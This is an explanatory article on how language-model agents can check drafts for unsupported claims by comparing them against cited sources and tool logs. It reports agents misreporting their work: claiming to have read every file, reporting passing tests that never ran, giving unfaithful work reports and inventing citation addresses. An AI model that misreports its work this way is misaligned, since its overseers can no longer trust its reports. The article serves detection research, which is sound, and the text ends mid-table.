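# How language-model agents can check their own output for unsupported content

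## What counts as unsupported content and what an agent can check it against

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as web search, file reading and code execution. It usually finishes by writing something for a person, such as a research summary, a code review or an incident report, and that person rarely looks at the work behind it. Some of the text may be unsupported. The agent may cite a page that does not contain the point, report a test it never ran, or refer to an earlier finding that nobody made.

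Unsupported content is any statement, true or false, that isn't backed by the agent's sources or the record of its work. An agent can check its own draft for such statements because it already has much of the evidence in the pages it opened and the output of the commands it ran.

Most research on the problem uses the word "hallucination", but its meaning has shifted. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied it to any part of a summary that the summarised article does not support. Others use it for plain factual error, or for answers that contradict the user's instructions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. "Unsupported"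 is narrower and easier to test, because a checker can compare the statement with the evidence.

### The agent, its log and its claims

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent of this sort as two parts: the language model, which writes the text, and a harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress. This division makes self-checking possible because the harness can keep a log of every tool call and its result that the model does not write. If the model writes "I ran the tests", the agent can check that statement against the log entry, which gives the test command and its output as evidence.

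The design in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) takes the separation further than most. The harness signs a receipt for each tool call with a secret key that the model cannot access, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. Each receipt holds the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts.

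A typical log holds the messages, the tool calls and their results, the files involved and the times. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a system for tracing coding sessions, stores these as raw records, and a separate tracing agent groups them into phases of work and links them to conclusions. The system treats only the raw records as standing on their own, and the grouping as an interpretation that a reviewer may need to question. It also keeps the full transcript because its capture points may miss some tool calls.

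A claim is the smallest statement in an output that can be checked on its own. "The client retries five times and the timeout is safe" contains two claims, since one can be true when the other is false. A claim also has to make sense out of context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check until it becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) defines a claim for use by software as a triple of the text, the type of evidence it rests on, and a list of references to that evidence, which may be empty.

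### A worked report

Suppose a company asks an agent to review a payments repository of 12 files, especially the client code that sends payment requests and retries any that fail. The log shows that the agent read 9 of the files, ran the tests once, with 41 passing and 2 failing, and opened one web page, a guide to retrying failed requests (A). The agent then writes a report with eight claims.

| | What the agent wrote | What the evidence shows | Status |
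|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I reviewed all 12 files" | The log shows 9 files read | Unsupported |
| 2 | "The test suite passes" | The log shows 2 failures | Unsupported |
| 3 | "The client retries five times" | One of the 9 files contains this setting | Supported |
| 4 | "The guide recommends at most three retries [A]" | Guide A contains this advice | Supported |
| 5 | "Five retries cause most outages [A]" | Guide A contains nothing about the cause of outages | Unsupported |
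| 6 | "A study found the same [B]" | The agent never opened B, and its address does not exist | Unsupported |
| 7 | "As we established earlier, the timeout is safe" | No earlier step established anything about the timeout | Unsupported |
| 8 | "The limit should be lowered to three" | The claim follows from claims 3 and 4 | Supported, as an inference |

The case is invented, but statements like claim 1 were common when Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five file-review tasks, including a go/no-go decision on shipping a payments service, for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They identified overclaims by comparing the work an agent reported with the work recorded, which doesn't require explaining why the agent overclaimed or judging the quality of its review.

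Claim 8 is supported even though no file or page contains it. Rashkin and colleagues count a statement as supported if it follows from the source by ordinary reasoning, including arithmetic. For example, a text that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558. Claim 8 requires a little more than arithmetic, since a reader must also accept that the guide's advice suits this client. But both of its premises are real, and the report includes them so the reader can weigh them. If claim 8 had rested on claim 5, which is unsupported, it would have been unsupported too.

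### Unsupported is not the same as false

Claim 3 is true and supported, and claim 2 is false and unsupported. The mixed cases cause the confusion.

A statement can be true and still be unsupported. In one of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined, a model dated a London mayoral election to 2016. The year was correct, but it came from the model's training, not from the article. The timeout in claim 7 may also be safe, but the claim still fails because the agent reports a finding it never made. A reader who skips checking the timeout because of that claim is relying on luck.

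A statement can also be false even though its source supports it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up an eye condition, "bixonimania", and in early 2024 put out two blog posts and two research reports about it. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a real and relatively rare condition. A check against the fake reports would have passed that answer. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only support, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. The wording of a statement also affects whether its truth depends on the source being right. "The guide recommends at most three retries" stays true even if the guide is wrong, while "three retries is the safe maximum" is false if the guide is wrong about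 the limit.

A statement can contradict its source and still be true. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. The claim "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination when checked against that passage, even though it is common knowledge.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction in symbols, with $R$ for the evidence and $c$ for a claim. $R \models c$ means that $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$, $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ contradicts it, and $R \not\models c$ means only that sufficient evidence is missing. An answer fails the test of support if it contains at least one claim with $R \not\models c$. It fails the test of correctness only if some claim contradicts $R$ or is a specific factual statement that is untrue.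 A correct answer with a true detail that $R$ lacks therefore passes the test of correctness but fails the test of support. In the worked report, claim 2 contradicts the evidence and claim 5 merely goes beyond it, and both are unsupported.

Whether a check tests for support or correctness can matter more than anything else about it. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 short answers for correctness, then asked various language models to label the same answers. The human annotator accepted 147 of the 300 answers that came from one small model, Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of those 147 when its prompt asked whether a short reference answer supported them, but only 40 when the prompt asked whether they were correct. Correctness is the sensible target for trivia questions with one-line reference answers, while support suits a report that cites its sources and describes its own work.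 Valjakka and colleagues exempt such evidence-based tasks from their criticism.

How well lack of support predicts falsehood depends on the model and the task. In the 2020 summaries, more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The relationship is less clear for Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, checked 1,609 of them on factual questions. In 39%, the answer was right and the cited passages fully supported it. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim. We can't tell how many of those unsupported claims were true, because "right" covers only the question the user asked. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Webb also acknowledges that the system may have drawn on parts of the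 pages outside the cited passages, and a checker can only judge whether a claim is supported by the evidence it has.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

An agent can use cited documents to settle claims about what a source contains and claims about the world that rest on a source. In a test from Rashkin and colleagues, a statement s passes if a typical reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is a passage. Claim 4 passes with guide A as P, and claim 5 fails. The test can't be applied to claim 6 because there is no P. A document cannot show whether the agent read it or whether its author was right.

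The log settles claims about the agent's work. It refutes claims 1 and 2 and shows that the agent never opened B. It also holds the contents of the files the agent read, so it supports claim 3 even though that claim has no citation. Basu chooses the check according to where the claim came from. The checker compares a figure from a tool with the recorded output, looks in the record for the premises of an inference, and confirms that a search reported as finding nothing was run and came back empty.

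The log is much better for refuting claims of diligence than for confirming them. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the model had received at least one line unique to it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the model had read less than half of the lines. Twelve files in the log would have shown that claim 1 was not invented, but not that the review was careful. A missing entry is also weaker evidence than an entry, because the harness may fail to record some kinds of tool call. A checker who relies on a missing entry therefore has to know that the log is complete.

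Some claims have no document or log entry to check them against. If the agent writes "most payment services wait longer after each failed attempt" without a citation or a search, the claim can only have come from the model's training. The agent can then use only the model's own signals: the probability it gave to the words, whether it produces the same answer when asked again, the confidence it states, and patterns in its internal activity. These signals can rank claims by how much they need checking, but they can't establish whether a claim is correct, because a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. In the same study that audited the word "hallucination", Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. They found that the detectors flagged answers with openly expressed doubt more often than confident errors, which readers have no reason to question.

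Three methods use this evidence. In a self-attribution check, the agent identifies where each claim came from (a tool result, a document, the user, the agent's earlier text or only the model) and checks whether that origin is real. A vocabulary blocklist is a list of words or patterns, such as "as we established earlier", that trigger a block, a rewrite or a closer check when they appear. A grounding score measures how far the available evidence supports a claim or a whole output. The simplest version is the share of claims with support, which is 3 out of 8 for the worked report.

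### How to measure a check

Each of these methods flags some supported claims and misses some unsupported ones. For example, suppose an agent's reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported, and a check flags 170 of the 1,000.

| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Let through | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

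The miss rate is the share of unsupported claims that the check fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A flag on a true but unsupported claim counts as correct, because the check tests for support rather than truth.

Precision depends on how common unsupported claims are. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same two error rates would give 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, and precision would drop to 14%. A person who keeps opening flags and finding nothing wrong will soon stop opening them.

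Many checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim is flagged. A lower threshold misses fewer unsupported claims but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a check's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of unsupported claims caught against the false-alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The worked report has five unsupported claims and three supported ones, which makes 15 pairs of one unsupported and one supported claim. A check that orders 12 of those pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC measures only how well a check orders claims, so it doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, for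 example whether 80% of the claims with a support score of 0.8 are supported.

AUROC changes little with the share of bad items, which is partly why *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), a comparison of nine detection methods on medical image models, uses it as the main measure. The same property makes AUROC a poor guide to daily use when unsupported content is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned that the ROC curve can look misleadingly good on imbalanced data and recommended plotting precision against the share of bad items caught. For example, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests detectors that look for the exact word or word fragment where a hallucination begins, which is only 2.4% of the fragments in the test data. A simple baseline detector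 reached an AUROC of 0.900, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision, was 0.330. That is far above the 0.024 expected from random guessing, but it still means about two wrong flags for every right one.

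## Listing the claims and checking that each cited source exists

The agent first lists the claims in its draft, identifies the source cited for each one, and confirms that the source exists. Every later check works from this list, so a claim missing from it won't be checked. Listing the claims requires a language model, and mistakes in the list are hard to notice. Ordinary software can do most of the work of confirming that sources exist.

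### From sentences to claims

Much of the later work follows Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had language models write short biographies of 183 people, and human annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Other annotators then compared every fact with Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in a response $y$, and $C$ is the trusted source, the score is the share of facts that $C$ supports:

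$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A checker that gives such a sentence a single verdict has to either reject supported facts or accept unsupported ones. The scoring formula also gives every fact the same weight and ignores omissions, so an agent can raise its score by adding trivial facts.

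*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a later system from Microsoft that extracts claims in stages. Software first splits the text into sentences and attaches the neighbouring sentences to each one as context. A language model then picks out the sentences with checkable content, clears up ambiguous wording and rewrites each sentence as claims that make sense alone.

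The selection stage sets aside advice, opinion and speculation, such as a tip to take public transport or a remark that a treatment "could revolutionize" medicine. When a sentence mixes these with a factual claim, the stage keeps only the claim. For example, it cuts "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps "up to" because that qualifier is part of what a checker has to test.

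These rules suit fact-checking against the web, but an agent's report needs different ones. The guidelines that Metropolitansky and Larson gave their human annotators exclude sentences about a failed search, such as "The search results did not find any indication of X". In an agent's report, such a sentence is a claim about the agent's own work, and the agent can check it against the log. Claimify would probably also drop claim 8 of the worked report, "The limit should be lowered to three", because it is advice. Advice can't be proved from a web page, but the reader may act on it, so the agent should keep it on the list with the claims it depends on.

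Splitting a sentence often leaves a pronoun without a referent. For example, *CREDENCE* (2026), a rule-based splitter, cuts a sentence about Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize at "and", so the second claim begins with "He" until a repair rule restores the name. Claimify also puts any context it infers in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a later checker can tell which words were in the original.

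Sometimes the context doesn't show what a word refers to. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader may not know who "they" are, which policy is meant or which year. Claimify's test is whether a group of readers would probably agree on one meaning. If a sentence fails, Claimify drops all of it, including any part that was clear. An outside checker may have no better option, but an agent checking its own draft can rewrite the sentence, which it should do for the reader anyway.

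Lost qualifiers are harder to catch, because the shortened claim still reads well. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that calls a man named Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If it is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a Miller who designs buildings could appear to support it. To measure the problem, they wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. When they searched with Google, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims.

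They also measured what extractors leave out, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. About 99% of the claims from both Claimify and another extractor, VeriScore, followed from the original text. But Claimify captured 87.6% of the checkable details, while VeriScore captured only 56.1%. So an extractor can list almost no unsupported claims and still skip nearly half of the details that need checking. Skipped details add to the true miss rate of the whole process, but a miss rate calculated from the list doesn't count them.

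### How a bad split hides an unsupported half

Suppose the agent had written claims 4 and 5 of the worked report as one sentence: "The guide recommends at most three retries because five retries cause most outages [A]." Guide A contains the recommendation but nothing about what causes outages.

| Split | Claims sent for checking | Likely result against guide A |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | A judge finds the recommendation and may pass everything |
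| Bad | "The guide recommends at most three retries"; "Five retries is more than the guide recommends" | Both pass, and the statement about outages has vanished |
| Good | "The guide recommends at most three retries"; "Five retries cause most outages"; "The guide gives this as its reason" | The recommendation passes, and the other two fail |

The causal link expressed by "because" needs its own claim, since the guide could contain both facts without connecting them. The error in the first row happens in practice. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reviews a trained splitter's mistakes. In one recurring pattern, the splitter left a multi-part statement whole, and the statement was accepted on evidence for only part of it.

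Claims can also be split too finely. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim that California banned plastic bags can be reduced to "California exists". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the tension between isolating each fact and keeping the context that gives it meaning.

Splitting claims may not make the verdicts more accurate. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had people mark the evidence for each part. Splitting helped a language model judge the rumours when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same block of evidence for the whole rumour, splitting brought no gain and often made the verdicts worse. An agent that splits its claims should therefore find the relevant passage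 for each part rather than attach the full page to every part. Even then, the split may not preserve truth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that ensures it does.

### Tracing a claim through the agent's notes

Many agents summarise pages into notes, merge the notes and write the report from the result, so an unsupported claim can enter at any step. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a system that takes the claims from Claimify and traces each one back towards the sources. The system needs a record of which texts the model used to produce each new text, and an agent's harness can keep one.

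VeriTrail starts with the texts that fed directly into the final report. Software splits them into numbered sentences, and a language model returns the numbers of the sentences that bear on the claim being checked. The software discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model cannot invent a sentence. The model then judges whether the evidence fully supports the claim. VeriTrail also splits a compound claim into parts, but only as a reminder that every part needs support. It gives its verdict on the whole claim, which avoids some of the loss of context that splitting can cause.

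The process then moves one step back and repeats. It ends at the original sources, or earlier if the claim fails a set number of times in a row. If the notes support a claim but the texts they were based on don't, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote the notes.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a shorter account of the system, gives the example of a claim that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. In the texts that fed directly into the final answer, VeriTrail found only the weaker point that such problems "may" contribute to slow sales, with no mention of China. One step further back, it found only that they influence China's electric-car market. None of the intermediate texts it checked supported the claim, so VeriTrail traced the error to the final answer.

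The number of failures required before VeriTrail gives up on a claim has a large effect on its errors. Metropolitansky and Larson tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on claims from summaries of novels and from answers about news articles. Their results convert to these error rates:

| Failures in a row needed to stop | Miss rate, novels | Miss rate, news | False-alarm rate, novels | False-alarm rate, news |
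|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 10.2% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 44.1% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

Requiring three failures removes most false alarms because the system gets more chances to find evidence it overlooked. It also gets more chances to accept an unsupported claim by mistake, and it missed almost half of the unsupported claims in the news articles.

### Pairing each claim with its citation

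Before the agent can check a source, it has to identify the claims that the source is meant to support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a parser, a program that works out the structure of a text by fixed rules. The parser reads reports in Markdown, a simple formatting language. It removes blocks of code, which may contain brackets that look like citations. It then finds the citations, including numbered references, footnotes and links, and expands a range such as "1–3" into three separate references. Finally, it splits the text into sentences and attaches the citations to them.

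Writers often put one citation at the end of a passage, so the parser also applies a closing citation to the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This is a reasonable guess about how language models cite, but it fails when a passage mixes sources. For example, in "The client retries five times. The guide recommends at most three retries [A]." the parser assigns guide A to both sentences. The first sentence came from a file in the repository, and the guide contains nothing about this client, so a check against A wrongly flags the first sentence as unsupported.

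The rule can also make an unsupported sentence look sourced. If the agent invents a sentence and places it before a cited one, a checker that only counts uncited claims will miss it. If the citation comes at the start of a passage, the rule leaves the later sentences without a source, even if they all came from the cited page. Onweller and colleagues don't report how often the rule misassigns a citation, so some of the unsupported claims they count may be pairing errors.

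An agent has less need to guess, because it wrote the text. As it drafts, it can record the source of each claim using Kamelhar's triples of text, evidence type and references. It can then use the backward rule only for reports that lack such a record.

### Checks that need no judge

Once a claim has a citation, ordinary software can answer some questions about it exactly.

To check whether a cited web address works, the software sends a request to it and reads the status code that comes back. Code 200 means the server delivered a page, and 404 means it found none. Code 403 means the server refused the request, often because it blocks automated visitors, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the page is missing.

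To check whether the agent opened a cited page, the software looks for the page's address in the log. An address that appears only in a list of search results doesn't count, since the agent saw only a title and perhaps a line or two of text. This check is often more useful than requesting the page again, because a server may now block a request for a page that the agent read an hour ago, while the log still holds the page's text.

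The software checks that a quotation appears in the cited page by searching the page's stored text for the quoted words. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, used this check while auditing 49,943 "skills", add-on packages that give agents new abilities. They asked a language model to list what each package can do, such as reading passwords or sending data over the network, and to quote a passage from the package as proof of each capability. A filter then removed every capability whose quotation did not appear in the package. The comparison ignored capitalization and extra spaces.

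The filter rejected 5.7% of the claimed capabilities. Some of them were true, but the model had misquoted the package despite understanding it correctly, and a single added or missing word caused a rejection. Wu and colleagues don't report how many were true, so the 5.7% can't be read as the share of invented capabilities. VeriTrail avoids these false rejections by numbering the sentences, so that the model returns only a number and the software copies out the exact words. This works for pointing to evidence, but a quotation in the finished report still has to be checked with the text search.

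A matching quotation shows only that the words exist in the source. In a sample of 69 packages, a panel of language models upheld 64.6% of the capabilities drawn from written instructions, all of which had to pass the filter. Human reviewers of a different sample, which also included capabilities found in code, accepted at least 87.7% of the cases they could decide.

### Invented addresses and dead ones

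A web address that doesn't resolve may be made up, or it may once have led to a real page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages saved since the 1990s. They call a failed address stale if the archive has a copy from any date. If there is no copy, they call the address hallucinated, meaning that the page probably never existed.

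They applied the test to answers from 10 systems on 100 research questions, and report a total of 53,090 addresses. Their counts for the individual systems add up to only 23,269, and the larger figure may include systems they left out of the analysis. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses failed to resolve, and between 3.0% and 13.3% appeared to be invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the lowest rate of invention. The highest rate was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep research mode, in which an agent runs many searches and writes a long report.

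The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that ran simpler searches. The agents' average mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5%. About two-thirds of its failed addresses were stale, which suggests that it was citing real pages from an outdated index. Four other OpenAI models had no stale addresses, so all their failed addresses were apparently invented. Fixing stale links requires a fresher index. To prevent invented links, Rao and colleagues propose a rule that an agent may cite only pages it has opened, and they suspect that OpenAI's agent already follows something like it.

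The archive test has errors in both directions. A real page that the archive never saved will count as invented once it goes offline, and an invented address may happen to match an archived page and count as stale. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, mainly because they did not count addresses that returned code 403 as failures. But the gaps in the archive raise the estimate of invented addresses, so it is safer to call the rates approximate.

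They also built the test into a small tool, urlhealth, which an agent can call while it writes. The tool gives each address one of four labels:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Live | The server returns code 200 |
| Dead | Code 404, and the archive has a copy |
| Likely hallucinated | Code 404, and the archive has no copy |
| Unknown | Any other code, or no connection |

In a second experiment, three models answered 435 expert questions with access to urlhealth and could replace bad addresses over several rounds.

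| Model | Not resolving before | Not resolving after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but an inconsistency makes the figures after correction less certain. A separate breakdown of GPT-5.1's addresses still lists 1.8% as likely hallucinated, although the total is 0.6%. The breakdown may include addresses that the model proposed and later replaced, but Rao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

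The addresses that the tool labels "unknown" matter more. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of them in a real browser and found that 11% were dead, while the rest were live or sat behind a paywall or a block on automated visitors. The sample came from answers written without the tool, but if the same share holds after correction, about 2% of all GPT-5.1's addresses are dead links labeled "unknown", several times the 0.6% that the tool confirmed. Almost none of the blocked addresses (status code 403) were dead, compared with nearly half of those where the connection failed, so an agent can retry the failed connections first. If it has already read a blocked page, it can rely on its log.

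The tool also depends on the model acting on its warnings. In early trials, the smaller gpt-5-nano called urlhealth, received the warnings and then proposed the same flagged addresses again. After up to 14 rounds, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were not live. A harness could prevent this failure by rejecting any address the tool has already flagged.

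### The worked report after these steps

The extractor has to change two of the eight claims when it lists them. Claim 6, "A study found the same [B]", can't be understood on its own, so the extractor has to rewrite it as "A study found that five retries cause most outages [B]." Claim 7, "As we established earlier, the timeout is safe", makes two statements, that the timeout is safe and that the agent established this earlier. If the extractor dropped "As we established earlier" as filler, it would delete the statement that could be disproved by checking the log.

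Three of the claims cite a source. Claims 4 and 5 cite guide A, whose address resolves and appears in the log as a page the agent opened. Claim 6 cites B, whose address returns a 404 error and doesn't appear in the log. If the archive has no copy either, urlhealth labels the address as likely hallucinated. Claim 6 fails this check, and the agent doesn't have to judge what causes outages to determine that. The other five claims cite nothing and need other checks.

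Claim 5, like claim 6, is unsupported, but it passes every check so far because its link is live and the agent opened the page. Checking support requires comparing the claim with the page. Onweller and colleagues found one broken link in 2,159 checks of GPT-5.4's citations, yet their judge found support for only 47.7% of the claims paired with those citations. The urlhealth results have a similar limit, since Rao and colleagues tested whether the replacement addresses were live, not whether the new pages supported the claims. If an agent replaced B with any working page about retries, claim 6 would pass these checks even if the new page didn't support it.

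## Self-attribution checks: comparing what the agent says with its log

Claims 1, 2, 3 and 7 of the worked report cite no source, so the citation checks skip them. A self-attribution check compares them with the agent's log instead. The similarly named self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate its own text more favorably, and it is one reason to have ordinary software do as much of the comparison as possible.

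### The procedure

The checker first labels each claim with its origin and finds the log entry or message that the label implies. It then compares the claim's scope and result with that entry or message and marks the claim supported, contradicted or unresolved. The checker looks for different things depending on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Where to look | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
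| Action | "I ran the migration" | Tool calls | Whether the call finished without error and had the right target |
| Observation | "The test showed a memory leak" | The output of the call | The figure or verdict |
| Earlier finding | "As established, the cache is unused" | Earlier messages and the tool results behind them | Whether the finding exists and had evidence |
| Who said what | "You asked for weekly reports" | The message and its sender | The author and the wording |
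| Memory or experience | "I have learned your preferences" | Records of what the agent stored and updated | Whether the memory process ran |

Basu has the model supply the labels itself, by adding an instruction to every prompt to tag each claim with its type and the receipt it rests on. Claude models complied about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. The software treats an untagged answer as having no evidence. A tag can be wrong, for example when the model labels its own inference as a tool result. Comparing the answer with the log still reveals some errors whatever the tag is, including a receipt number that doesn't exist, a count that differs from the recorded one, and a report of "no results" after a search that found some.

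The right log entry is easier to find if every claim must cite one. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), software rejects any claim that lacks a usable pointer, such as the number of a log event, before any check begins. The system checks a claim that something happened against only the events it cites, but it searches every recorded call to confirm that a tool was never used. If a claim needs interpretation, a judge receives the claim and the cited record but not the conversation that produced the claim.

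A logged call may have failed, so a call that matches the agent's claim is not enough to support it. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) places a program between the agent and its tools that sorts each call into one of four outcomes: it finished normally, it returned an error, the tool rejected it before running it, or the tool crashed partway. Only a call that finished normally can support a statement that the agent did something. The target must also match, so a record of editing one file can't support a claim about another just because the second file's name contains the first's.

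The order of events also affects what a log entry can support. In Kim and colleagues' LEDGER system, a "checked_by" link runs from a change to the later step that tested it. If a test passed before the last edit, the final code could still fail it, even though the log shows a pass.

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, use the same three verdicts and give a reason with each "unresolved". The reason shows whether nobody checked the claim or the records could not settle it. An unresolved claim may need only a test that the agent can still run.

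### Four claims from the worked report

To check a claim about actions, such as "I reviewed all 12 files", the checker takes the list of files in the repository and looks for content from each one in the tool results. If it finds content from only 9, the log contradicts the claim, provided that the log is complete. The checker can't rely only on calls to the file-reading tool, because a search command may also print part of a file. If the agent handed some files to a subagent (a second agent that does part of the job), the subagent's reading counts too.

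The claim "The test suite passes" is an observation, and the log contradicts it because the only recorded test run had 2 failures. If the agent had edited the code after that run, the result would apply to an older version, and the claim would be unresolved. The checker also has to confirm that the command ran the tests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a session in which the agent reported "All tests pass" although its commands had only searched the text of the test files.

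The claim "The client retries five times" should be based on a file, and one of the 9 files the agent read contains the setting. The log supports the claim, but the checker should also look for other code that overrides the setting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every result, although the page's own code still requested 100. The worked report's log shows no override, but the agent left three files unread. "The retry setting is five" would be safer wording, because the files the agent read are enough to support it.

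Suppose an agent writes, "As we established earlier, the timeout is safe." The sentence contains two claims. The first is that the timeout's safety was established earlier. The checker searches all earlier messages and tool results and finds nothing about the timeout, so the log contradicts this claim. The second claim, that the timeout is safe, is unresolved because no step tested it.

Suppose the agent wrote "the timeout looks safe" ten steps earlier. That message shows that the agent made the claim, but it is not evidence that the timeout is safe. If it counted as support, an agent could turn any guess into a finding by repeating it. The checker therefore has to trace the earlier message back to a tool result, a document or the user. Maxwell applies a similar rule to an agent's long-term memory. The database accepts only entries signed for an approved kind of origin, and the software cannot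 sign the model's own prose. In a test, the database blocked all 50 attempts to store such prose and all 50 entries with forged signatures.

### How much automatic checkers catch

Basu tested the receipt system on 1,800 simulated answers, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error.

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
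| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as an observation | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the test had equal numbers of each type of error and the six rates average 87%, so the overall figure may be a few points too high. Basu acknowledges that natural errors may be subtler than inserted ones.

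Real text can be much harder to check, as tests of Maxwell's checker show. The checker first uses a small language model to find sentences that report a completed action with an outside effect, such as sending a message. It skips negations, conditions and quotations, then compares the remaining claims with the receipts. It was right on 93.2% of 250 stored examples, but 150 of these were paraphrases or cases that Maxwell had written, and the rest came from chats without any tools. On 60 live exchanges with real tool calls, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 supported ones, a false-alarm rate of 38%. At those error rates, if one reply in ten were unsupported, only about 22% of its flags would be correct.

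### Claims to have read everything

Smyth and colleagues' OverclaimBench applies the check for claim 1 on a large scale. Its five tasks cover two document collections and three code repositories, each with 100 to 519 files to review. All the files fit within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

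Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Software counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it. A language model then checked the agent's final report against the list of unread files to determine whether the report disclosed that the agent hadn't read them.

Even under this generous rule, 67.9% of the runs left at least one file unread. Of those runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report, one that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

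Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Smyth and colleagues checked which defects each report mentioned.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
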